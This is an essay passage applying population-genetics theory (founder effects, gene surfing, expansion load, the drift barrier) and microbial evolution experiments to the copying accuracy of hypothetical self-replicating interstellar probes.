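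Cooper (2016), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Under Various Modes of Reproduction*, attributes the persistence of harmful variants to "competitive refugia", places where carriers compete only with one another. In his model of a clonal population, 11% of individuals carry a harmful mutation when every offspring moves to a random patch. That share rises as more offspring stay where they were born, and the increase occurs in patches that contain only carriers. He chose tiny patches, with room for two or three individuals, and a mutation rate of 10% to make the effect large, so only the direction of the effect is relevant to probes.

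Refugia depend on what limits the number of probes a system sends out. Under what biologists call soft selection, every place produces the same number of offspring whatever variants live there. This would apply to a fleet if a fixed supply of ore or a programmed quota set each system's output. A system full of slightly faulty probes would then send out as many as any other. Under hard selection, faulty probes build fewer copies, so their system sends out fewer. According to Cooper, earlier theorists found that limited migration makes harmful variants more common under soft selection but not under hard selection.

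Isolation has to be very strict to keep out immigrants with a large advantage. *A dynamical phase transition in a model for evolution with migration* (Waclaw, Allen and Evans, 2010) models clonal organisms that move one way between two habitats, each favouring different variants. Above a critical migration rate, which could be lower than the mutation rate, immigrants and their descendants replaced the variants best suited to the second habitat. The model treats population sizes as continuous, so it leaves out the chance loss of rare immigrants. Still, it suggests that a small, steady flow of probes from older systems could determine which variants prevail in younger ones.

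### The time a takeover needs

The barrier of 10⁻⁹ is the eventual result of a process that may never finish. Suppose one newcomer arrives in each system every thousand generations. If it has no appreciable advantage, its descendants take over the system one time in a thousand, so each system is taken over about once in a million generations. During the 10⁴ generations of the example fleet's expansion, only about one system in a hundred would be taken over.

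Even in a well-mixed fleet, selection would have too little time to remove weak mutators. Over T generations, selection multiplies the share of a mutator with disadvantage d, relative to its rivals, by about exp(−dT). If d is 10⁻⁹ and T is 10⁴, the mutator loses only 0.001% of its share. For selection to cut the share to about a third in that time, d would have to be 10⁻⁴. Selection in a well-mixed fleet could therefore control error rates only down to about 10⁻⁴ over 10⁴ generations, compared with 10⁻³ in a fleet of isolated systems. Isolation raises that limit by a factor of ten, not the factor of a million that the equilibrium figures suggest.

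The difference grows slowly with time. Wiley assumes that probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light and spend a few decades in each system building the next ones. If a copying generation takes fifty years, 10⁸ generations take 5 billion years. By then, selection in a well-mixed fleet could act on disadvantages as small as about 10⁻⁸, still ten times the equilibrium barrier.

Large advantages spread faster, but still slowly if the systems are full. A newcomer with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over the system it enters. If one newcomer arrives every thousand generations, the variant would take roughly 50,000 generations to spread from a system it already fills to the next. The edge of the example fleet is about sixty steps from its centre, so the variant would need around 3 million generations, or 150 million years, to get there. Probes expanding into empty systems at Wiley's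 estimated speed, a twentieth of the speed of light, would cover the same distance in about 6,000 years, assuming stars are 5 light-years apart.

Wiley doubts that the social collapse of a civilisation would spread from star to star, because neighbouring systems would have so little contact with each other. The same lack of contact would protect a careless lineage of probes from a careful one, since the careful lineage could not remove mutators from systems it never reached.

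### Failure without a rival

Some faults eliminate a lineage even when it has no competitors, because a probe that can't build a working copy leaves no descendants. This kind of selection is far less sensitive than selection through competition.

Suppose each sound probe in a half-empty system builds two working copies before it wears out. An error that reduces this to 1.98 makes almost no difference to a lineage without competitors, since its numbers still nearly double each generation. If each further error reduces the number of working copies by another 1%, the lineage can collect 68 errors and still replace itself. The 69th brings the average below one copy per probe, and the lineage begins to die out. If harmful errors occur once per thousand copies and competition removes none of them, this takes about 69,000 generations. Errors that stop copying outright take effect at once, but the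 lineage could survive an average of up to 0.69 of them per copy, because at that rate half of its copies would still work.

When the probes in a system die out because of their own copying errors, probes from elsewhere can resettle it. Extinction is random in Barton's model, but here it would be more common in lineages that copy less accurately, so resettlement would favour the more accurate ones. This would be selection between systems, and newcomers would not have to compete with residents. It would be very slow, however. By the same arithmetic, a lineage with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ would take 69 billion generations to fail, so this process could not favour a lineage with an even lower rate over it on any realistic timescale.

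### What models of probes assume about contact

The only probe models that deal with competition between variants are about predators, mutants that consume other probes for raw material. The models' conclusions depend heavily on which probes can meet.

In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, mutants feed on their ancestors and also mine the materials that the ancestors use. Two equations track the total number of each type. In the worked example, the ancestors would grow at a rate of 1 on their own, and the mutants at 0.75 without prey. The mutants still drive the ancestors to extinction, even if the mutation occurs only once, because every encounter between the two types adds to the mutant population and subtracts from the ancestral one.

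The equations contain no distances and no separate systems, so any mutant can encounter any ancestor anywhere. This is the well-mixed assumption again, and it is why the mutants replace their ancestors completely. The mutants also benefit as soon as they consume their first prey. A mutator gains nothing comparable, and an antimutator near the barrier gains about one part in a billion, so the ease with which predators take over in this model is little evidence about whether accurate copiers would.

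*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) does include space. Forgan placed 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy and joined them into a network with only one route between any two stars. Predators and prey interact only with those at the same star, and a fixed fraction of both leaves along each link. With a flow parameter of 10⁻³, all the systems went through similar cycles of growth and decline and then settled down. When he reduced the parameter to 10⁻⁹, the network took 200 to 400 million years to reach equilibrium, but the final totals were much the same.

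In both Forgan's model and Maruyama's result, less migration mainly slows the process rather than changing its outcome. But Forgan's equations treat the number of probes as continuous, so a millionth of a probe can found a population at a new star, and no lineage ever dies out by chance. The model therefore contains no drift and cannot show whether a variant with a slight advantage would survive its first few generations in a new system.

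Wiley argues that predators could not stop an expanding fleet. Probes can attack one another only within a planetary system, since catching one in flight at a tenth of the speed of light is hardly feasible. Predators, like their prey, have to pause to replicate. If they replicate less often, they may catch up in one direction, but the prey are spreading in every direction. A mutant predator that arises on one side of the fleet can at most leave a "predator shadow", a region beyond it that the original probes never reach. Predators could enclose the fleet only if they arose independently at many points around its edge.

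His argument applies to any variant, predatory or not, that starts behind the frontier and travels no faster than the probes ahead of it. This includes a variant that copies more accurately. Such a variant could not replace the lineages on the far side of the fleet while they were still advancing. Probes at the frontier would compete only with their immediate neighbours for the next empty star.

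## What do founder events at the frontier do to effective population size?

The first probe to reach an empty star at the frontier settles it. That probe usually comes from one of the outermost settled systems, so it descends from that system's founder, which descends from the founder of the system before it. Each population along the way may grow to a thousand, but only one or a few of its members settle the next system.

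Slatkin and Excoffier (2012), in *Serial Founder Effects During Range Expansion*, showed that in a one-dimensional habitat a series of founder events is equivalent to drift. Each new settlement is a random sample of the last one, just as each generation is a random sample of the one before in ordinary drift. A variant's frequency therefore changes from settlement to settlement as it would from generation to generation in a single well-mixed population. They call the size of that equivalent population the effective number of founders, and their formula for it accounts for growth within settlements and migration among them.

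### A chain of single founders

Suppose one probe founds each system in the example fleet. It builds two daughters and wears out, each daughter does the same, and after ten doublings the system holds about a thousand probes. One of these, picked by chance, founds the next system. When a population's size goes through a regular cycle, its Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of its sizes, which the smallest sizes dominate. Here the sizes are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so

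Ne ≈ 10 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 5.

When the population consists of one probe, every variant except the founder's is lost, so no diversity passes from one system to the next.

With an Ne of 5, drift outweighs selection on fitness effects smaller than about 20%. A direct calculation roughly agrees. An error that arises while a system is filling up can reach the next system only if the next founder happens to carry it. Selection over ten doublings blocks only about 4% of errors that lower fitness by 1%, about a third of those that lower it by 10%, and about 80% of those that lower it by half.

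A typical harmful error in the example fleet has an s of 0.01, which makes Ns 0.05. The 1/(sN²) law doesn't really apply here, because it assumes that new errors and selection have reached a balance. That takes about a hundred generations when s is 0.01, and a founder event interrupts this chain every ten. The law would put the floor at four harmful errors per copy, but long before the error rate got that high, probes would fail to build working copies and the chain would end.

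Selection against mutators is even weaker, because their harm is delayed. Suppose a mutator arises in one of the founder's two daughters and adds one harmful error per thousand copies. It loses only about 0.04% of its share before the next founder leaves. If that founder carries the mutator, every probe in the new system inherits it, and selection has no accurate copiers there to favour.

Founder events do not create errors, however, so strong drift at the frontier matters only if the error rate is already high or something raises it. Sixty systems at ten generations each make about 600 copying generations. Without selection, a lineage would collect on average 600U harmful errors on the way to the edge, which is 0.6 if U is 10⁻³ and 6 × 10⁻⁷ if U is 10⁻⁹.

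The leading probes might not wait for ten doublings. If a founder sends its first daughter straight to the next star, that daughter will arrive before any probe the founder's population builds later. If such lineages lead the expansion, the population behind them has no influence on the frontier, and the effective size along the leading line is one. But this line reaches the edge in about 60 copies instead of 600, so it has a tenth as many chances to pick up an error.

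### Gene surfing

A variant can become common at the frontier simply because it arose there. Biologists call this gene surfing. Hallatschek and Nelson, in *Gene surfing in expanding populations*, say it happens because individuals at the edge reproduce without having to share limited resources, and because their offspring start out close enough to the edge to stay there.

They demonstrated it with a computer model of a population spreading along a line of sites, each with room for a fixed number of individuals. Once the population was advancing steadily, they labelled each individual near the front by its position. Descendants inherited the labels, which had no effect on growth or movement. Eventually the whole front carried a single label. In repeated runs, the surviving label usually came from the outer part of the front. It seldom came from the extreme tip because, although each individual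 there had the best chance of passing on its label to the whole front, there were very few of them.

In the example fleet, how far a variant spreads would depend greatly on where it arises. A variant with no effect that arises in a full system has a one in a thousand chance of taking over that system. If it instead arises in the blueprint of one of the first ten founders to leave the origin, and those ten lineages each produce an equal share of the fleet, about 100 million probes will carry it.

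*Towards an improved understanding of molecular evolution* (2019) points out that surfing is easily mistaken for selection, because both can make one variant very common. Finding the same altered routine in every probe in the outer systems would therefore not show that the alteration had helped them.

### Expansion load

Harmful variants can surf too, if selection is too weak to remove them at the edge. The resulting loss of fitness is called expansion load. In *Expansion Load and the Evolutionary Dynamics of a Species Range*, Peischl, Kirkpatrick and Excoffier (2015) simulated a population spreading along a row of sites that initially held about a hundred individuals each. Ninety per cent of new mutations were harmful, and each changed fitness by 0.5%. A site's growth rate and capacity both depended on the average fitness of its residents.

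Without recombination, the case closest to probes, the expansion went in bursts. Harmful mutations built up at the front until it slowed, and sometimes the front populations died out. Fitter individuals from the interior then moved in and started a new advance, which slowed in turn. With recombination, the front settled to a slow but steady pace, and interior lineages seldom replaced those at the front because mating with the residents diluted their advantage.

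These rescues depend on hard selection, because a front slows down enough for others to catch up only if its faults reduce its output. Under soft selection, as Peischl and colleagues note, expansion load can grow indefinitely without slowing the expansion. In a fleet with programmed quotas, errors that still let a system meet its quota could likewise accumulate without slowing the expansion.

Hard selection might not help the example fleet much either, because the fleet is only sixty systems deep. A chain of systems that advances 1% more slowly than its neighbours ends up about half a system behind, so the neighbours have little chance to take stars from it. A chain slowed 10% by errors would end up six systems behind, far enough for faster lineages to spread sideways in front of it.

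The load could also last long after the frontier has passed, because better lineages spread so slowly between full systems when newcomers are rare.

The simulated load was less severe when the population spread over a surface instead of along a line. Peischl and colleagues attribute this to the larger effective population at the front, where sites could also receive fitter individuals from other parts of the front. A fleet spreading in three dimensions should benefit even more. When the example fleet reaches its full size, nearly 50,000 systems lie on its surface. The probes in each system may descend from a chain of single founders, but these lineages differ, and neighbouring ones can compete.

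### Bacteria spreading over agar

Researchers can watch this happen over many generations in microbes. In *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*, Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues (2020) grew lines of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* on agar plates for 39 days, or about 1,650 generations. They had switched off a gene needed to repair copying mistakes, so the bacteria mutated unusually fast. Every three days they took about a million cells from a random point on the edge of each colony and put them in the middle of a fresh plate. Because each transfer moved so many cells, the drift came mainly from growth at the edge rather than from the transfers.

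The experiment started with twelve lines, two of which were excluded because of contamination. In the other ten, mutations accumulated at a nearly constant 3.1 per day, or about one every fourteen generations. At the end, all ten lines grew smaller colonies in three days than they had at the start, with the radius shrinking by an average of 95 micrometres per day over the whole experiment.

However, average colony size did not change significantly during the first 12 days. In that period, the ratio of mutations that altered proteins to mutations that did not was about 1.5 times what it would be if selection had no effect. This suggests that helpful mutations were spreading and roughly offsetting the harmful ones. Many of the early mutations affected the cell's membrane and wall, where changes may help cells spread outwards.

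Between days 12 and 21, colonies shrank significantly and the average new mutation was clearly harmful. From day 12 onward, the excess of protein-altering mutations was no longer significant. Bosshard and colleagues suggest that the bacteria had used up most of the easily available improvements, so the steady accumulation of harmful mutations became visible. After day 21, the average effect of new mutations again did not differ significantly from zero. That may mean that a damaged cell has more ways to improve, or only that ten lines were too few to detect a further decline.

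Bosshard and colleagues ran no well-mixed lines of their own and instead compared their results with earlier studies in liquid culture, where the fitness of *E. coli* rose and protein-altering mutations remained in excess. Colony size is also an imperfect measure of fitness, because a thinner colony can cover more agar with the same number of cells. Even so, a decline in all ten lines is good evidence that harmful mutations can build up at an expanding edge despite a large total population.

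The error rate limits its relevance to probes. Drift can act on many mutations in a line that picks up one every fourteen generations, but on few in a fleet with one harmful error in a billion copies. Early improvements might also be rarer in a carefully designed probe than in a bacterium new to agar, which would leave a fleet with a high error rate less to offset its decline.

### Expansions in the wild

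Some natural populations show similar patterns, although they are harder to interpret. The clearest parallel is USA300, a strain of antibiotic-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* that spread across North America, because it is a bacterial clone. *Range Expansion and the Origin of USA300* found that distance from Pennsylvania explains about half of the variation in the strain's core genome, and suggests that this share may be due to drift from repeated founder events. This is evidence of surfing in general, but it doesn't show that the surfing variants were harmful.

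Evidence of harm comes mostly from sexual species with two copies of each gene. *Allele surfing causes maladaptation in a Pacific salmon of conservation concern* measured the ratio of genetic diversity at sites that affect proteins to diversity at sites that do not, which tends to rise when selection is less effective. The ratio increased with distance from the salmon's likely ice-age refuge, and distance explained 73% of its variation. But *Demographic history shaped geographical patterns of deleterious mutation load*, also on a Pacific salmon, found no significant relationship between distance and the total number of harmful mutations. The share of these mutations present in both copies of a gene did rise with distance, leaving no working copy to mask their effects.

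*Serial founder effects slow range expansion in an invasive social insect* reports that founder events have slowed the spread of invasive Asian honeybees in Australia. Small populations at the edge lost variants of the gene that determines sex, and bees with two identical copies of that gene do not survive. A clonal probe has no such gene, and it has no second inherited copy of its blueprint to mask a fault. For probes, the total number of errors matters most, and the salmon studies do not consistently show that this number rises.

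### Pulled and pushed waves

A larger population in each system can help surprisingly little at the frontier. How much it helps depends on which part of the population drives the expansion. In a pulled wave, individuals reproduce fastest where they are sparse, so the few at the leading edge drive the expansion. In a pushed wave, growth behind the edge drives it, because individuals do better when others are nearby, which ecologists call an Allee effect.

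Hallatschek and Nelson measured drift at the front by the rate of decline in the probability that two individuals there carried different labels. They defined the front's Ne as the size of the well-mixed population in which this probability would fall at the same rate. In pulled waves, Ne rose as about the 0.3 power of the number of individuals per site, so making each site's population ten times larger only doubled Ne. Ne was markedly higher when they stopped growth at sites with ten individuals or fewer.

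They also derived the distance over which a front loses most of its diversity. This distance is half of Ne multiplied by how far the front advances per generation. If a fleet spread along a line at one system every ten generations and had an Ne of 300 at its front, the front would lose almost two-thirds of its remaining diversity every 15 systems. After 60 systems, only about 2% of the original diversity would remain.

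Birzu, Hallatschek and Korolev (2017), in *Neither pulled nor pushed*, worked out how the strength of drift depends on the degree of cooperation. In their main model, the growth rate per individual is

r₀(1 − n/N)(1 + Bn/N),

where n is the number of individuals at a site, N is the site's capacity, r₀ is the growth rate of an isolated individual and B is the strength of cooperation. If B is 2 or less, the wave is pulled. The time that drift takes to remove diversity from the front then grows only as the cube of the natural logarithm of N. If B is 4 or more, this time grows in proportion to N. In between they found a class they call semi-pushed, in which growth comes mainly from behind the edge but rare advances by a few leading individuals still cause large fluctuations.

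The table applies their formulas to systems of a thousand probes and systems of a billion. Its second column shows how much faster a probe replicates at the best population density than it does alone.

| Type of wave | Greatest gain from company | Drift time grows as | Increase from 10³ to 10⁹ probes per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled (B = 0) | None | ln³N | 27-fold |
| Semi-pushed (B = 3) | 33% | √N | 1,000-fold |
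| Fully pushed (B = 4) | 56% | N | 1,000,000-fold |

For the pulled wave, ln³N is about 330 with a thousand probes per system and about 8,900 with a billion, so this millionfold increase in population would slow drift by a factor of only 27. The values themselves are not estimates of Ne, because the law leaves out a constant that depends on the details of growth and movement.

A fleet's expansion would probably be pulled, because builders want a probe that can replicate alone, and such a probe replicates best where no other probes are using the ore. Builders could instead program each new arrival to wait until several others had joined it. This would produce a pushed wave, but it would delay settlement, and a mutant that ignored the instruction would get a head start toward the next star.

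These models assume short, random movements along a line, so they describe a fleet of directed spacecraft only loosely. Their Ne measures how soon the lineages of two individuals at the front meet in a common ancestor, and it predicts the strength of selection only roughly. Barton's results for populations that die out showed how poor that prediction can be. Peischl and colleagues also note that selection at a frontier becomes more effective as the growth rate falls, since each settlement then spends more generations filling up.

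### Larger parties and longer waits

Builders could weaken the founder effect by sending more probes to each new system, or by letting the population there reproduce for longer before it sends probes onward. The table gives the harmonic mean for a chain of systems that each hold up to a thousand probes.

| How each system starts | When the next founders leave | Ne of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | After ten doublings | 5 |
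| Ten probes | When the system is full | 35 |
| A hundred probes | When the system is full | 210 |
| One probe | After 167 generations | 77 |

If the example fleet's 10⁴ generations are divided among sixty systems, the wait before the next founder leaves is 167 generations. That gives selection time to act on errors that lower fitness by 1%. About half of these errors would fail to reach the next system, compared with 4% when the next founder leaves after ten doublings. But each founder still carries only one blueprint, so every new population starts without diversity.

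A large founding party helps only if its members come from different lineages. Ten daughters of the same probe carry nearly identical blueprints, so they provide little more variation than one founder. Ten probes from ten neighbouring systems would be better, because each could bring a blueprint with a separate history. Selection could then act on the differences between those blueprints as the new population grew, much as it can when founders from many places resettle an empty system. At the frontier, though, neighbouring systems may also share a recent founder.

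### Long jumps from the interior

Some probes might fly past the nearest empty stars and settle far ahead of the frontier. Paulose and Hallatschek (2020) modelled expansions in which the chance of a jump falls as a power of its length, in *The impact of long-range dispersal on gene surfing*. In their model, each site fills immediately with copies of its first arrival, and any settled site, even one deep in the interior, can send out the next jump.

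If long jumps are rare enough, the population still advances as a continuous front, and each variant occupies a sector that widens outwards. With more frequent long jumps, separate settlements appear ahead of the main population and grow until it absorbs them. Each settlement starts from a single founder, so it contains only one variant. Whether the whole population keeps its diversity then depends on how many of these settlements it absorbs.

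In the middle range, the main population absorbs only a modest number of large patches each time the age of the expansion doubles, and one variant can eventually take over by chance. When long jumps are even more frequent, they produce so many patches that much of the original diversity survives. Paulose and Hallatschek found both outcomes in simulations on a line and a surface. They expect the extra mixing to reduce the advantage of being near the edge, which should weaken surfing.

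Even the middle range may be slow to lose diversity. By their approximate formula, an expansion in three dimensions with a jump exponent of 3.5 would absorb about 64 patches per doubling of its age. The example fleet's 10⁴ generations contain only about 13 doublings, so this kind of drift would remove roughly a fifth of the diversity. But the surviving diversity would lie between patches, so selection within any one patch would still have little variation to act on.

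Villiger and Paulose (2022), in *The influence of explicit local dynamics on range expansions*, dropped the assumption that sites fill immediately and found that the rate at which diversity declines also depends strongly on growth within each settlement. Distant settlements helped preserve diversity in their model too.

Flight time makes long jumps less effective for probes than for the organisms in these models, whose long jumps take no longer than short ones. Suppose a probe flies at a tenth of the speed of light and the frontier advances at a twentieth, as Wiley estimates. A probe launched from 100 light-years behind the frontier needs 2,000 years to overtake it, and by then the frontier has moved another 100 light-years. To reach an unsettled star, the probe has to aim more than 200 light-years away, because lineages from the edge will already have settled the nearer stars.

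## Do living populations behave as the theory says?

No self-replicating probes exist to measure, but the theory can be tested on living species, whose effective population sizes (Ne) differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. If drift limits copying accuracy, species with a larger Ne should make fewer harmful errors per copy. Microbes allow a more direct test, because researchers can keep populations at different sizes and see whether their error rates rise or fall as they evolve.

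### Error rates across species

To measure a mutation rate, researchers start many lines from one ancestor and repeatedly cut each line down to a single individual. Drift is then so strong that all but the worst mutations accumulate as if they had no effect. At the end, the researchers sequence the genomes and count the mutations.

In *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012), Way Sung and colleagues compared such measurements with estimates of Ne. Mutation rates per letter of DNA were lower in species with a larger Ne and in species with more coding DNA, the part that specifies proteins. The drift barrier would explain both patterns. Selection responds to the total number of harmful errors per copy, so a species with more working DNA should have fewer errors per letter.

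The same group then counted a different kind of error, mutations that insert or delete DNA letters, in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016). Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so an added or missing letter shifts every later group. Most of these mutations therefore disable the gene they fall in, which makes their number in coding DNA a reasonable stand-in for U. The group compared seven bacteria and eight eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as yeast, plants and animals). The table shows six of the fifteen species, with rates calculated from the paper's figures.

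| Species | Ne | Insertions and deletions in coding DNA, per generation | Rate × Ne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 × 10⁴ | 0.07 | 1,300 |
| Fruit fly | 9 × 10⁵ | 0.01 | 9,000 |
| *Mesoplasma florum* (bacterium) | 1 × 10⁶ | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Baker's yeast | 8 × 10⁶ | 0.0008 | 6,000 |
| *Escherichia coli* (bacterium) | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.0001 | 26,000 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* (bacterium) | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.00006 | 29,000 |

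On a logarithmic scale, differences in Ne account for 89% of the variation in this rate among the fifteen species (r² = 0.89). Correcting for shared ancestry, which can make related species resemble each other, lowers the figure only to 83%. Among single-celled species alone, the figure is 66%.

The slope is roughly what the theory predicts. If the barrier is proportional to 1/Ne, a tenfold larger Ne should mean a tenfold lower error rate. In these data, the rate falls about 5.4-fold. When Sung and colleagues also counted the noncoding DNA that selection seems to preserve, the drop was 7.4-fold, which is within statistical error of ten.

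The level of the error rate fits the theory much less well. A clonal population should stall where U is about 1/Ne, to within a factor of about ten, but *E. coli* makes about 26,000 times that many errors. The size of the available improvements may explain part of the gap. Sung and colleagues estimate that in most organisms an antimutator has to lower the insertion and deletion rate by more than about 0.1% to 1% before selection can favour it. They assume that each error reduces fitness by 1% and that frequent exchange of DNA soon separates antimutators from the errors they prevent. Under the same assumptions, and with mutators ten times as common as antimutators, the balance described earlier would give *E. coli* its actual error rate if each mutator changed the rate by about 0.2%. If *E. coli* were strictly clonal, the changes would have to be fifty times smaller.

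This gap would matter a great deal for a fleet if it carried over. Extending the line through the fifteen species to an Ne of 10⁹ gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful errors per copy, while the simple theory gives 10⁻⁹. Over 10⁴ generations, a lineage would pick up half an error on average at the higher rate and a hundred-thousandth of an error at the lower one. If organisms' error rates are so far above 1/Ne because their repair systems change in tiny steps, the rate for a probe whose checks either work or fail might be much closer to 1/Ne.

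### Is the correlation circular?

Biologists can't measure Ne directly, so they usually infer it from genetic diversity at sites not under selection. In a species with one copy of each gene, this diversity is about 2Neu, where u is the mutation rate per site. They measure the diversity and u, then solve for Ne. But if the measured u is double its true value, the estimate of Ne will be half what it should be, so random measurement errors alone would make species with high measured mutation rates appear to have small populations.

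This was the main reason for studying insertions and deletions. Sung and colleagues estimated Ne from single-letter changes alone, so there is no reason to expect an error in that measurement to recur in a separate count of insertions and deletions. The two kinds of mutation also arise differently, and cells repair them partly with different systems. The paper's supplementary analysis indicates that measurement error in u is far too small to produce the correlation.

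That answers the worry about measurement error, but another form of circularity remains. In the same data, the two mutation rates are closely correlated (r² = 0.90). Diversity varies only about 200-fold among the fifteen species, while the estimates of Ne vary more than 20,000-fold, so much of the spread in Ne comes from dividing by u. If something other than population size kept diversity within narrow limits, dividing by u would produce a negative relationship between mutation rate and Ne whatever the true population sizes were. Helpful mutations could limit diversity in this way by repeatedly sweeping through large populations and wiping out variation.

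Sung and colleagues partly answer this by comparing mutation rates with diversity itself, a comparison that involves no division. If Ne were unrelated to the mutation rate, species with higher mutation rates should have more diversity. They tend to have less, though Sung and colleagues describe the correlation as marginal.

The rival explanations also have problems. If copying accuracy had reached a physical limit, that limit would have to differ about a thousandfold among cells that use much the same chemistry. If mutation rates had evolved to make adaptation as fast as possible, larger populations should probably have higher rates, since they can make better use of helpful mutations. The number of cell divisions per generation matters in animals, but it cannot explain why rates differ so much among single-celled species, which all have one division per generation.

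### The dispute over animals

Among vertebrates, the case for the barrier is weaker because generation length varies so much. Mutations accumulate in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so animals that breed late pass on more of them, even if their DNA repair is just as good. These animals also tend to have small populations, so Ne and the mutation rate per generation could be correlated for reasons unrelated to drift.

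In *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025) tried to separate these effects in eight mammals. They split each species' rate into the mutations that accumulate before puberty and the number added each year of adult life. The yearly rate was significantly lower in species with longer generations. It was about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site in humans and nearly five times that in mice. Humans still pass on more mutations per generation than mice, but only because they accumulate them over many more years.

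The simple barrier predicts the reverse, because mice have a far larger Ne and should have the more accurate cells. Zhu and colleagues propose a modified version in which the harm a mutator does depends on lifespan as well as on the error rate. A mutator that adds errors every year does more damage per generation in a species that breeds late, so selection against it is stronger there. Selection still stops where a mutator does too little harm. The pattern comes from only eight species and could easily change with more data. *Somatic maintenance impacts the evolution of mutation rate* reports consistent results from simulations, in which the effect of population size on mutation rates depended strongly on how well animals maintained their bodies.

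The theory may also have difficulty explaining the human mutation rate. Under the values that Saeidi and colleagues assume, a variant that adds three mutations per child has a disadvantage of about 0.02%. With an Ne of 20,000, drift overwhelms disadvantages below about 0.0025%. So only mutators that add fewer than about 0.4 mutations per child, or roughly half a percent of the usual 75, could spread freely in humans. The barrier can explain the human rate only if many variants that weak exist.

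How organisms reproduce should matter too. In the theory Lafond and colleagues use, free recombination raises the barrier about fiftyfold when each error reduces fitness by 1%. The fruit fly and *Mesoplasma florum* have nearly the same Ne, and the fly's mutation rate is about seven times higher. The theory predicts a higher rate in the fly, but a fly's DNA goes through many cell divisions per generation and the bacterium's through only one, which could account for the whole difference. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem surprising that bacteria and sexual species fall on much the same line. They suggest that many bacteria exchange DNA often enough to behave like sexual species in this respect.

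A probe is more like a single-celled organism than a mouse, so the disagreement over animals bears on it only indirectly. But like a late-breeding mammal, a probe may store its blueprint for decades between copies. Any radiation damage to the stored blueprint that the checks miss adds to U, and a fault that weakens the protection does more harm the longer a probe waits before copying.

### Bacteria close to extinction

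Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017), in *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, watched mutation rates evolve in populations with an extremely small Ne, whereas comparisons among species reflect millions of years of unobserved history. They started 40 populations from a strain with faults in two systems, one that proofreads DNA during copying and one that repairs mismatched letters afterwards. Its mutation rate was up to 4,500 times normal. Half the populations grew on a rich medium and half on a sparse one. Every day the researchers restarted each population from a random colony, which had grown from a single cell. They did this 50 times, over about 1,250 generations.

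Cutting a population to one cell about every 25 generations gives an effective population size (Ne) of about 12, so drift should have overwhelmed selection on any mutation that changed fitness by much less than 8%. Fitness fell, as expected, and eleven populations died out, nine of them on the sparse medium.

The mutation rate rose in some populations and fell in others, although the researchers had expected little systematic change because selection was so weak. They measured the rate by counting how often cells became resistant to each of two antibiotics. In the last living samples of the extinct populations they could test, resistance to streptomycin arose significantly more often than in the ancestor. In 19 of the 27 surviving populations they could test, resistance to the other antibiotic, nalidixic acid, arose significantly less often than in the ancestor.

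Part of this contrast comes from sorting among populations. Those whose error rates rose were more likely to die out, so the survivors were bound to have lower rates on average. This kind of selection needs no rival and could also act on isolated systems of probes. But sorting alone would not push most survivors below the ancestor's rate, so antimutators must have arisen and taken over within populations.

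The drift barrier allows for that because the ancestor's error rate was so high, perhaps as high as 0.9 fitness-affecting mutations per copy. In lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017) calculates that bacteria dividing in two are certain to die out eventually if they make more than 0.69 harmful mutations per copy. An antimutator that halved a rate of 0.9 would eventually gain an advantage of several tens of per cent, well above the 8% threshold. Singh and colleagues suggest that the advantage may have been even larger in populations near collapse, where another harmful mutation could be fatal.

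The researchers could not tell why the mutation rate rose in the populations that died. Mutators may have spread along with helpful mutations, or accumulated because mutation kept producing them.

A probe fleet would start with far rarer errors. At its designed error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, all 40 populations together would have had about one chance in 20 billion of producing even one harmful error during the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that selection can improve copying even at an Ne of 12 when errors are common enough to threaten survival, and that lineages can die out when selection fails to do so. Its error rates were far above the range in which errors are too rare for selection to act against a mutator.

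### Three population sizes

Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, grew *E. coli* for 1,000 days and varied population size by moving a tenth, a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth of each culture into fresh medium each day. Some populations began with a normal strain and others with one that lacked a gene for mismatch repair. At the end, the researchers took individual cells from the populations, grew about 25 lines from each cell through repeated one-cell bottlenecks, and sequenced the lines to measure the new mutation rates.

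The table shows how the rate of single-letter mutations changed.

| Share transferred daily | Ne | Generations in 1,000 days | Normal strain | Strain without mismatch repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 3,300 | No significant change | No significant fall reported |
| 1/10,000 | 7.5 × 10⁶ | 13,300 | Rose 1.3-fold | Fell 17% |
| 1/10,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³ | 23,300 | Rose 1.5-fold | Fell 42% |

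Whether the mutation rate rose or fell depended on where it started, as the theory predicts near a drift barrier. The normal strain makes about one mutation in its coding DNA per 700 copies. In the smallest populations 1/Ne is about one in 1,300, so selection on small changes to the rate would be weak and mutators could accumulate. The strain without mismatch repair makes about one such mutation per eleven copies, which is high enough for selection to favour a lower rate at all three population sizes.

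The differences between the rows are less clear evidence. Smaller populations went through more generations, because a culture diluted ten-million-fold has to double many more times each day to recover. The smallest populations therefore had seven times as many generations to change, in either direction, as the largest. This may be why the repair-deficient strain improved most where Ne was lowest, although selection should be least effective there. The middle row also fits the simple rule poorly. With an Ne of 7.5 × 10⁶, selection should easily oppose a mutator that raises the normal rate by a third, yet the rate rose. Wei and colleagues mention mutators spreading alongside helpful mutations as another possible cause.

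None of the repair-deficient populations could restore the missing gene, so they must have become more accurate in other ways. The researchers conclude that *E. coli* has a good deal of unused capacity for accurate copying. This fits Lynch's argument that selection does not keep each layer of checking as accurate as possible. A probe whose builders had made every layer as accurate as they could would have less room to improve after losing one.

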